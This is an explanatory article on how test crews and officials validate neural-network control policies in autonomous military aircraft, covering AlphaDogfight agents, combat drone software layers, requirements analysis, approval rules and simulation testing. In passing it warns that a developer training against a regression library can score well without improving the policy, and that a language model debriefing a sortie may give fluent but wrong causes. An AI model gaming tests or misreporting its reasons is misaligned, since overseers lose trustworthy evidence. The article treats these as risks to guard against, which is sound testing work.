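# How operators validate and diagnose learned control policies in autonomous military aircraft

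## What a learned control policy is and where it sits in the aircraft

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what an aircraft senses into commands. Its behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts the network's numbers over a great many simulated flights, rather than from rules written by engineers. The US Air Force has tried such policies in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and is now buying uncrewed combat jets whose tactical software may contain them. Test pilots, engineers and service crews have to judge whether these aircraft behave acceptably, but they cannot do so by reading the software.

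### One control cycle

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail an agent (the software that runs a learned policy) that flew a simulated F-16 in a dogfighting contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none.

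The simulator sent the agent a list of numbers 50 times per simulated second: its own position, speed, acceleration, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, speed and attitude. The agent's network converted these into four numbers, for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The flight controls acted on them, and the simulator calculated both jets' new positions before the next cycle. A full 300-second fight contained 15,000 of these decisions.

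Inside the network there is only arithmetic. Write o for the list of inputs and a for the command. A network with one hidden layer, the kind Pope and colleagues used, computes (leaving aside any final scaling):

a = W₂ · max(0, W₁o + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are tables of weights fixed during training, and max(0, …) replaces every negative number with zero. The network carries no plan from one cycle to the next, so a long climbing turn results from hundreds of separately calculated outputs. The full agent had three such networks, each trained to specialise in different parts of a fight, and a fourth that chose ten times a second which of the three would control the aircraft.

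On a real F-16, a flight control system sits between the network and the control surfaces. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, explains that the airframe does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. The flight control system keeps it flyable, and the pilot's stick input amounts to a "request" to that system. Agents on the X-62A made the same kind of request through stick, rudder and throttle. Their input was simpler than a pilot's because the aircraft gave them the opponent's state directly. Search estimates that this took perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that agents interpreted live infrared data in later X-62A flights.

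### How training sets the behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives an observation (the list of numbers), takes an action (the command) and gets a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the mapping from observation to action. Training repeatedly runs a simulated flight, finds which actions led to high total reward, and shifts the weights to make those actions more likely. Pope and colleagues took up to a month to train each of their three manoeuvring networks. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes millions of simulated dogfights a day, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions for an agent that evades missiles. These are the developers' own counts, and they do not show how varied the flights were.

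The reward is where human intent gets in, and it gets in indirectly. The contest simulator paid out only when an aircraft pointed its nose almost exactly at the opponent from between 500 and 3,000 feet, which an untrained network would hardly ever manage. So Pope and colleagues added terms of their own, with advice from fighter pilots: for getting behind the opponent, for closing the distance, against coming too near, against flying too low. The altitude term shows what this does to a safety limit. With h for height in feet, it was

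r = −4 · [1 − 1 / (1 + e^−(h − 1300)/20)]

The penalty for flying low was about 0.03 per step at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet, and nearly the full 4 at 1,200 feet. Dropping below 1,000 feet lost the fight. But the same reward sum also gave one of the networks up to 3 per step for holding the opponent in its sights. Training therefore discouraged low flight without ruling it out, and engineers have to watch the finished policy to find out whether it ever flies low.

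### Why the weights do not read like a program

In a hand-written autopilot, a minimum altitude is a line of code. A reviewer can find the line, check it against the requirement and test what happens on either side of the limit. A learned policy has no such line. Each manoeuvring network that Pope and colleagues built had 12,288 neurons in its hidden layer. If a network of that width had 30 inputs and four outputs, it would hold about 430,000 weights, and no single weight would set a minimum altitude of, for example, 1,000 feet. The program that runs the network is short and is the same whether the policy is good or bad. Reviewers can check line by line that it multiplies correctly, but they can't tell from it what the aircraft will do.

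*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned interception policy whose simulated engagements ended when the aircraft reached the target. Engineers then flew it six times against a stationary virtual target, which was only a point in the air, so the aircraft passed through it and kept flying. This had never happened in training, and in three of the six engagements the aircraft made a visibly aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view. An engineer who knew the training goal might well have predicted this manoeuvre, but nobody had programmed it, and it would have been hard to predict from the weights alone.

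### What officials mean by "non-deterministic"

Official accounts often call learned agents "non-deterministic." In an Air Force news story, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) says the X-62A dogfights proved that "non-deterministic" artificial intelligence can be used safely in aerospace. Taken strictly, the word is often wrong. A deterministic function always returns the same output for the same input, and a network with fixed weights, run on fixed hardware, can do that. The interceptor's turn could have been repeatable and still have surprised everyone. Officials mostly seem to mean that nobody can predict what the policy will do in every situation it may meet, which is more a limit of human knowledge than a property of the software.

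Real randomness does come in, by several routes. One is sampling. The training method that Pope and colleagues used, soft actor-critic, has the policy return a probability for each possible action and then draws one. It even pays for variety, since it maximises the expected sum of

r + α · H

where r is the reward, H (entropy) measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much that spread is worth. This helps the agent explore in training. In flight, engineers can switch the drawing off and always take the central choice, though developers seldom publish whether they did.

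Hardware is a less obvious source of variation. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on identical inputs using two kinds of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. They suspected rounding but did not confirm it. At fifty cycles a second, the difference compounded until it sometimes turned a win into a loss. They addressed this by cutting every input to six decimal places and every command to two during training. On a real aircraft, sensor noise and timing add more variation. A reading that arrives one cycle late changes the input, and no two flights produce the same stream of readings.

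If the policy itself is repeatable, engineers can replay the recorded inputs from a flight on the ground and get the same commands. But repeatability does not show what commands the policy will produce for an input that nobody has tried.

Distrust of this kind kept machine learning out of the cockpit for a long time. Pope and colleagues wrote that a lack of trust had limited the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service to deterministic, rule-based software. Kohler goes further and says machine learning was "historically prohibited due to high risk and lack of independent control". The X-62A addressed the lack of independent control by carrying safety pilots who can disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler cites no regulation, so the prohibition may have been a firm rule or simply what approving authorities would accept.

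The same story calls the X-62A flights the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems, a claim that holds up better if limited to software that chooses manoeuvres itself. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how NASA and Boeing flew neural networks on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009. The early networks estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls. Later ones, flown from 2006, learned during the flight and corrected the control commands. The networks improved pitch control under structural damage, but with faulty control surfaces the results ranged from a slight gain to occasional roll oscillations caused by the interaction between the pilot and the system. Those networks assisted a conventional controller while a pilot chose the manoeuvres.

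### The layers of a combat drone

The Air Force's main programme for such software is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters and takes direction from them. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reported in June that two models, the FQ-42A and FQ-44A (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as prototypes), had been cleared for production. Six companies won places in a pool to supply the software that chooses the manoeuvres, and three began competing immediately. By September, the Air Force was planning for at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

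An order passes down through several layers before anything on the wing moves.

| Layer | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's order | Sets the task, such as patrolling an area | A pilot in a crewed fighter, or a crew at a ground console |
| Mission autonomy | Chooses manoeuvres that carry out the order; the likeliest home for a learned policy | A software company |
| Flight autonomy | Flies those manoeuvres and keeps the aircraft stable; includes the autopilot | The aircraft's manufacturer |
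| Control surfaces and engine | Move the aircraft | The aircraft's manufacturer |
| Run-time assurance, between or beside the layers | Checks commands in flight and changes or replaces unsafe ones | Depends on the design |

Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a General Atomics test of the function at the top of the table. For more than four hours, a person on the ground sent mission-level commands to a YFQ-42A, and Collins Aerospace software flew the aircraft accordingly. Run-time assurance is harder to place in the table, because Shield AI's *Hivemind Solutions* lists run-time assurance monitors, built to the industry standard ASTM F3269-21, as part of its mission autonomy product, Hivemind.

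A government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), keeps the layers separate. It defines how mission autonomy and flight autonomy exchange data, so that any compliant software can direct any compliant aircraft. An Air Force colonel described the buying strategy as "mission autonomy sold separately" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). Anduril demonstrated this separation in February 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, a YFQ-44A completed a set of test tasks under Hivemind, switched to Anduril's own mission autonomy without landing, and flew the same tasks again.

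The split has an engineering reason as well as a commercial one. *BVR Sim* (2026) used a tactical policy trained only on a simulated F-16 to direct four other fighters, without retraining it. The policy won 45.5 percent of its duels on average when the low-level controller was tuned to each aircraft, but 13.2 percent when the controller kept its F-16 settings. The experiment used one fixed, rule-based opponent and only its aggregate results survive, so it is weak evidence about tactics. It does suggest that a tactical policy can move between airframes if a lower-level controller handles the differences.

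The U.S. Air Force also expects the split to make approval easier. Its briefing slides, *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), say that A-GRA "minimizes airworthiness impacts" when new capability arrives. The reasoning is that a company can update its mission autonomy every week if the software that keeps the aircraft flying stays the same. This is sound but incomplete, because a policy can issue a flyable command that is tactically foolish or takes the jet towards another aircraft, and a stable autopilot will carry it out. Separating the lower layer from the "AI pilot" doesn't make that layer trustworthy either. An autopilot miscalculation caused the April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*.

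Mission autonomy can also combine neural networks with other methods. Shield AI says that it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", among other techniques. Aurora Flight Sciences, another entrant in DARPA's contest, combined learning with expert systems, hand-written rules and classical guidance methods (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2022). Public accounts of the CCA products refer to "AI pilots" but rarely specify which functions a network performs. This limits what outsiders can conclude, because reviewers can read hand-written rules but have to probe a network to find out how it behaves.

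### The operators and their three questions

Several groups judge the agents. Test pilots and test engineers, many of them at Edwards Air Force Base in California, fly with the agents or against them. Aerospace America describes a lieutenant who sat in the front seat of an F-16 as it dodged imaginary missiles while neither he nor the pilot behind him had control. He found it "extremely nauseating". Service crews then try the aircraft themselves. In April 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how squadrons will use the drones, flew the YFQ-44A on several sorties with ordinary airmen in place of test pilots. The unit's commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, compares the software to a student pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. He says it must show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before it moves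 on to harder tasks.

All these people are trying to answer three questions, which public statements tend to run together:

- Does the policy meet its requirements?
- Is the aircraft safe if it does not?
- Why did it do that?

How well a policy fights, whether the aircraft is safe, and why the policy makes its choices are separate questions, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A policy might win nine fights in ten and fly into the ground in the tenth, while a reliable safety mechanism can protect an aircraft whose policy is useless. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the X-62A dogfights. This is encouraging about safety in those fights, but we can learn little from it about how well the agent fought or what drove its choices.

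Why a learned policy took a particular action is the least settled question. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* defines explainability as the ability to make clear why a machine learning algorithm took an action or made a decision. Jensen wants his pilots to debrief the software after a sortie as they debrief one another, by asking a large language model what the autonomy did at a given moment and why. The model's answer could be fluent but wrong about the cause, so pilots would need an independent way to check it.

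## Setting the requirements and the route to approval

Test crews cannot judge whether a learned policy meets its requirements until someone writes requirements that can be tested. "Fly safely and fight well" is too vague to test, because two honest engineers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether the aircraft did it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works through this task for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Run-time assurance would correct any command that threatened a collision or took the wingman out of the test range. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a research Learjet, with a safety pilot on board.

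### Turning a wish into a test

Every other requirement depends on the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the policy should work. Have Leash would take place by day, in clear weather, inside a test range and within a fixed band of altitudes. The formation would have two aircraft, with no adversary and no other traffic nearby except perhaps a photography aircraft at a safe distance. The lead would fly manoeuvres that the team had planned. If an unexpected aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take over until it had gone. If any other condition was no longer met, the pilots would end the test.

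The plan relies on the two pilots and the ground crew to notice when a flight leaves this domain. That is reasonable for two aircraft in clear daylight, but an uncrewed jet far from its operator would have to detect many of the same conditions itself.

Inside the domain, the requirements differ in how strictly they apply and in what happens when the aircraft breaks them.

| Requirement | Form it takes in Have Leash | Response to a breach |
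|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Distance to the lead stays above a fixed value | Run-time assurance corrects the command, with the safety pilot as backup |
| Airspace boundary | The wingman stays inside a mapped area | The same |
| Structural and flight limits | Limits on g, airspeed, angle of attack and control-surface movement | A monitor hands control to the safety pilot |
| Formation behaviour | Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose stays at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail | The safety pilot decides whether to intervene |
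| Performance | The wingman holds its assigned position, within a set error, for a set time | The test point fails |

Hobbs and colleagues call the formation rules soft constraints because a brief breach can be harmless. Crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly may not matter, but staying in it wears the aircraft and can cause a loss of control. Engineers would penalize breaches in training, and the safety pilot would watch for them in flight.

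A requirement can be ambiguous even when it specifies a number. One soft constraint limits the wingman's closing speed to 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the lead, but the accompanying formula computes the difference between the two aircraft's horizontal velocities. A wingman moving sideways around the lead at a constant distance has a closing speed of zero but a large velocity difference, so it could meet the limit as written but exceed it under the formula.

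Here is a badly written requirement for minimum distance:

> The wingman shall keep a safe distance from the lead at all times.

It gives no distance, no points to measure between and no consequence. A usable version might read like this, with figures that are only illustrative:

> The two aircraft's reference points shall stay at least 150 feet apart while the agent is engaged, in daylight, inside the test range, and with the lead turning at no more than 2 g. Engineers shall compute this distance 50 times a second from both aircraft's recorded positions. Each position may be wrong by up to 10 feet, so a computed distance below 170 feet counts as a breach. After a breach the safety pilot shall take control, and the agent shall not fly again until engineers have found the cause.

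The distance is the ordinary straight-line one. With E, N and U for position east, north and up, and W and L for wingman and lead, the aircraft passes if

√[(E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²] ≥ 170

Hobbs and colleagues define separation the same way but leave the minimum value open. They also point out that an aircraft can be at a permitted distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a breach. In the illustrative case, a wingman assigned a place 300 feet from the lead is 130 feet outside the minimum separation. If it closes at 10 feet per second, the safety pilot has 13 seconds to react, but at 100 feet per second the safety pilot has only 1.3 seconds. The team therefore also needs a limit on closing speed.

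This requirement also applies to the whole aircraft, not just the policy. If run-time assurance prevented every breach but had to intervene on 40 of 100 flights, the aircraft would pass despite having a poor policy. Engineers therefore need to count interventions as a separate measure of performance. They also have to decide beforehand how many clean flights are enough, which is a statistical question.

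### Finding the missing requirements

A team that writes limits one at a time can easily leave some out. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the team an orderly way to search for them. Engineers using older methods mostly trace what happens when a part breaks, but a neural network can command a turn into another aircraft while doing its arithmetic correctly. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can also come from a design error, a human misjudgement or two sound components that interact badly.

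A Test Pilot School project called Have Raider used STPA in 2015 for a similar formation test with conventional control software. By their own account, Hobbs and colleagues were the first to apply it to a neural network bounded by run-time assurance. Their analysis went as follows:

1. Name the losses that nobody will accept. The team named five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals.
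2. List the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss. There were six: flying too close to another aircraft or terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, manoeuvring so hard that it harms the pilot or airframe, losing data, and failing to carry out the planned operations.
3. Turn each hazard into a safety constraint. "Aircraft loses control" becomes "aircraft shall maintain control."
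4. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
5. Go through the signals in that structure and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
6. Write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, and write a requirement against each scenario.

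In the wingman's control structure, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the run-time assurance, which passes them on or replaces them with the nearest safe command. A control selector then sends either that output or the safety pilot's commands to the airframe. A separate envelope monitor switches the selector to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds a flight limit or the pilot asks for control.

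In one unsafe control action between the run-time assurance and the selector, the run-time assurance does not provide a command when one is needed to keep a safe distance or stay inside the boundary. The hazards are a loss of separation and an exit from permitted airspace. The team found three ways this could happen.

| Causal scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data stops flowing between the run-time assurance and the selector | The selector shall alert the pilot when it receives no signal |
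| No safe command exists | The run-time assurance should alert the pilot that it cannot find one |
| The pilot or engineer turns the run-time assurance off, then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the boundary | The cockpit interface will check for an existing breach and alert the crew before they turn it back on |

In the last scenario, every component works and the crew do something ordinary, so engineers who looked only for broken parts would probably have missed it.

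The requirement on the network is much looser. The team reasons that the network could command a collision because its training took no account of the safety constraints. Engineers should therefore train it with penalties for breaking the limits, with run-time assurance active, or both. But a penalty only discourages a behaviour, as the altitude term in Pope and colleagues' dogfighting agent showed, so protection must rely mainly on the run-time assurance, the envelope monitor and the pilot.

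The analysis also changed the design. The team saw a need for six more signals, two of which record the inputs and outputs of the network and of the run-time assurance. Engineers will need those recordings to replay a flight and find out why the aircraft turned. The team also added a check that each test starts far enough from the lead and the boundary for protection to be possible.

Have Leash was a plan, and Hobbs and colleagues describe their detailed requirements as early research. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and the team leaves designers to set acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions. A bigger difficulty for combat drones is that the analysis often relies on the safety pilot. If the run-time assurance sends nothing, the selector hands control to the pilot, and if the wingman heads for the lead's jet wash, the pilot has to notice. Anyone who adapts this analysis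 to an uncrewed jet must rework every scenario that ends with a person on board taking the controls.

### Who approves what in the United States

Approval of a learned policy involves more than one office. An airworthiness authority judges whether a particular aircraft, in a particular configuration, is safe to fly within stated limits. AFACPO's *Documents Under Review*, a list of defence policy documents, dates the Pentagon's airworthiness policy, Instruction 5030.61, to 3 December 2024. A flight-test safety review then covers the planned test, including its hazards, safeguards and conditions for stopping. An STPA would be useful in such a review. Hobbs and colleagues were turning theirs into an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe.

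Developmental testing helps engineers find out whether a design works and where it fails. The main advice on learned software is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). A second Department of Defense guidebook (September 2025) covers autonomous systems. Both apply to an agent in a combat drone.

Operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions, closer to combat. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives the general policy. A department manual issued the same day, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Artificial* (2024), assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational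 test plans for major programmes and others under its oversight.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, also requires senior approval for most weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

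Many aircraft with learned policies would never reach this review. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and exempts semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the targets. A neural network could therefore control a combat drone's every turn without senior approval, as long as a person picks the targets. The drone would still need rigorous verification and realistic testing. The Department of Defense also requires technology in such weapons to be suitably "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But it is mainly the airworthiness and test authorities who decide whether the network manoeuvres acceptably.

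As of March 2026, the directive's latest update dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and describes it as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse risks such as friendly fire. The deadline passed in early September, and press coverage up to early December mentions no reissued text. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, though the Pentagon may have an update it has not released.

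Changing definitions could affect a drone programme more than changing procedures, because an aircraft's classification determines whether senior officials review it at all. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter wording because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

The testing organisations may also change. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Pentagon office for unmanned systems is expected to take on developmental testing, and a joint task force operational testing. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo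 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability. A command that wants drones quickly would be a less independent tester than an outside organisation.

Europe has no binding common equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and the European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI is advisory. Civil aviation bodies have gone into more technical detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers training data, the learning process and explanations, but deals with software that assists or works alongside people and leaves reinforcement learning for later. That is a large gap for combat aircraft, whose manoeuvring policies mostly come from reinforcement learning. The industry standard ASTM F3269 avoids the problem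 by limiting what a function can do when engineers cannot fully verify it, and Have Leash treats its network the same way.

### Approving the policy again after retraining

A programmer who corrects a line of ordinary code can usually trace which functions depend on it and test those again. The effects of retraining a network are harder to trace. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron is active for all the inputs on one side of a dividing plane. If training changes one of the neuron's output weights by δ, the corresponding command shifts by δ times the neuron's activity for each of those inputs. A correction for low-level turns can therefore change how the aircraft flies a head-on pass at 20,000 feet. Retraining usually adjusts most of the weights at once, and though many of the resulting changes in behavior may be too small to notice, engineers have to test to find the large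 ones.

The Department of Defense directive calls for a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Officials have to judge whether retraining a network changes it that much. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a comparable September 2026 rule for counter-drone weapons, which bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule does not cover combat aircraft, but if the Pentagon extended it to them, retraining should count as a material change until tests show otherwise.

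The safest course is to retest every new version fully, in simulation and in flight, because this requires no assumption about where the behaviour changed. Engineers can rerun simulations overnight, but each flight takes aircraft, crews and range time, so flight testing would soon fall behind if a company updated its software every week.

A regression set takes less work. Engineers keep a library of scenarios, including every past failure, and run the old and new versions through it. They can also feed both versions the recorded inputs from real flights and look for the largest differences in their commands. But comparing single commands can mislead because small differences compound, as they did between the two graphics processors Pope and colleagues used. The library also covers only what somebody thought to include. Testers should withhold some of the scenarios from developers, because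 a developer who trains against the library can get a good score without improving the policy.

Another approach is to keep the safety layer fixed while the policy changes. Have Leash included tests of the run-time assurance with a scripted controller in place of the network. Such evidence remains valid after retraining because it does not depend on a particular policy. This is the most practical basis for frequent updates, but it covers only the hazards that the safety layer guards against. A retrained policy could still fight worse, linger in jet wash, or reach the limits so often that the safety layer flies much of the mission.

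The best arrangement is probably for engineers to keep the safety layer fixed, run the regression set on every version, and return to flight testing when a version brings new sensors, new tasks, a wider operating domain or a jump in interventions. A change to the safety layer would require a full retest.

All of this requires someone to keep monitoring the aircraft after it enters service. The Department of Defense directive requires monitoring to identify changes that need more testing, but monitoring looks uneven in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.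 The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### Moving an agent to another aircraft

Mission software can move between aircraft that share the A-GRA interface, but the evidence about that software moves less easily. Take an agent that has learned to turn back when it is 10,000 feet from an airspace boundary. The radius of a level turn, in the approximation that Hobbs and colleagues use, is

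R = v² / (11.26 · tan φ)

where R is in feet, v is speed in knots and φ is the bank angle. At 400 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 8,200 feet. An aircraft that flies straight at the boundary and starts its turn at 10,000 feet stays inside, with 1,800 feet to spare. If the next airframe can bank only 45 degrees at that speed, the radius grows to about 14,200 feet and the same decision takes the aircraft 4,200 feet over the line. The agent has not changed, but its boundary tests no longer apply.

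Tests of how the agent interprets an order, or of whether its messages follow the interface standard, should carry over fairly well. Results that depend on turning performance, sensors, delays or structural limits need new tests. *BVR Sim* found that a policy won far less often when it directed other fighters through a badly matched controller, which suggests that tactical results need new tests too.

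A Navy demonstration in December 2025 followed this pattern. Southern Maryland News Net reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A target drones, standing in for combat aircraft, against two simulated adversaries while a virtual F/A-18 directed the drones. The Navy and Shield AI had validated the basic control laws for the BQM-177A in August, before trying the mission. The Navy concludes that stand-in aircraft speed up testing. That is plausible, but the account does not compare Hivemind's behaviour on a target drone with its behaviour on a combat aircraft.

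### The case for an agent manual

Crews also need rules for supervising these agents. In an essay for War on the Rocks, a test pilot who has flown with the drones' software argues that these rules belong in a separate manual that applies to every airframe, not in the manuals for individual aircraft. The Air Force already has similar manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. The pilot has reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. He contends that operators still can't learn from existing guidance how to tell clever but unexpected behavior from a fault.

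The manual would sort tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A human pilot thinks of close air support and long-range strike as different jobs, but an agent trained to support troops from a rectangular patrol area might adapt more easily to strike than to a patrol area with another shape. The manual would express risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare. If part of a patrol area closed and agents began cutting the corner, crews could diagnose the behaviour in shared terms and pass a fix across the fleet without amending each aircraft's manual.

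The pilot rejects three alternatives. He thinks combat crews should decide what is useful, rather than senior leaders telling units how to use the agents. He finds it too vague for aircraft manuals simply to warn crews to expect the unexpected. He also rejects amending the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, because he considers it too general for limits on individual functions.

His proposal has the same problem as the transfer of evidence. The risk that an agent will cross a boundary depends on the airframe's turning circle as well as the task, so one probability cannot apply to the whole fleet. Retraining may also make the figure obsolete before the squadron receives the manual. The Air Force could put the common vocabulary and task categories in the manual and keep the probabilities in a separate data sheet for each combination of agent version and aircraft.

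The pilot wants crews to accept some behaviour that nobody anticipated. This also conflicts with the way the Pentagon approves weapons, because the Department of Defense directive requires testing to give confidence that systems "function as anticipated". Requirements can satisfy both if they define acceptable outcomes and leave the agent free to choose how to reach them. Crews can let an odd turn continue if the aircraft stays within its limits. They have less reason to do so if the limits are vague or they have only a second or two to decide.

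## Testing the policy in simulation

Once a team has testable requirements, it can try a policy against them thousands of times in simulation before anyone flies it. If the simulated aircraft crashes, the team only has to restart the run. Search describes how the teams that prepared agents for the X-62A first worked with the flight software connected to a simulated aircraft, then moved to the flight hardware and wholly simulated engagements, and only after that to live flight.

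### Choosing the scenarios

Engineers first break the operating domain into quantities that the simulator can vary. For a formation flight like Have Leash, these might be the starting distance, the closing speed, the altitude, the lead's turn rate, the wind and the error in measured position. Six quantities with five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. In pairwise testing, engineers choose runs so that every value of each quantity appears with every value of every other quantity, which here can take only 25 runs. This catches faults that occur only when two conditions coincide, such as a strong wind and a tight turn. But 25 runs can contain at most a fifth of the combinations of three conditions. They would probably miss a fault that also requires a large position error, so teams add random draws from the whole domain.

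A policy that handles the hardest cases may still fail easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) rejects testing only the hardest cases for self-driving cars, because this works only if the autopilot always picks the most suitable action available. Nothing in a neural network guarantees that. Training can even favour the hard cases. Pope and colleagues trained two of their three manoeuvring networks entirely from positions where one aircraft already had the other in its gun range. One of these networks did best from head-on attacking starts, while the third network, trained on a wider mix, did better from neutral ones.

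The opponent is part of the scenario too. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of increasingly capable opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for DARPA's contest. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A more capable one recognised the stage of the fight and picked a scripted response, and the best had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. Pope and colleagues trained their agent against thirty opponents as well as itself, but a human adversary may still fly in a way that none of the thirty did.

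### Scoring many candidates

Training yields many versions of a policy, and the team has to choose one. Pope and colleagues compared 13. Each version flew 100 fights against each of three opponents, taking both sides of 50 starting positions. The starts were split almost equally between attacking, defending and neutral. The team ranked the versions by wins minus losses and entered the top scorer, version 9b, which won 191 fights, lost 57 and drew the rest.

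That ranking suits a contest, but it mixes safety failures with combat results, which a test team would want to keep apart. Flying too low counted as one loss, the same as being shot down. Altitude losses ranged from none, for 9b and two other versions, to seven in 300 fights. Eight of 9b's wins came because the opponent flew too low. A test team would reject any candidate that failed a safety requirement before comparing how well the others fought.

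Engineers can also record how close each run came to a breach. Because the simulator holds both aircraft's exact positions, they can apply the 150-foot limit from the earlier example directly and compare the results with the 170-foot test on error-prone measurements to see how often that test raises a false alarm. Each candidate should fly the set twice, once with run-time assurance off to expose the policy's own breaches and once with it on. For real tests, where time is scarcer than in the simulator, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) favours leaving such guardrails on, because they correct the system near a limit and let the test continue.

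When a version is chosen because it had the best record of many candidates, that record tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose that each of the 13 versions had a 1 percent chance of dropping below the minimum altitude in any fight. Any one version would have about a 5 percent chance of 300 clean fights, but the chance that at least one of the 13 would do so is about 48 percent. Version 9a had three altitude losses and version 9b had none, but they differed by only a day of training, and luck could easily explain the difference. The chosen version should therefore fly scenarios that played no part in its selection.

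### The AlphaDogfight score

Eight teams entered the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. The champion, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none, the same score that Pope and colleagues' runner-up achieved. That score is easy to misread. Heron's agent won mostly with quick, very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft met head-on. The pilot got past those first passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring aggressively, and he still lost.

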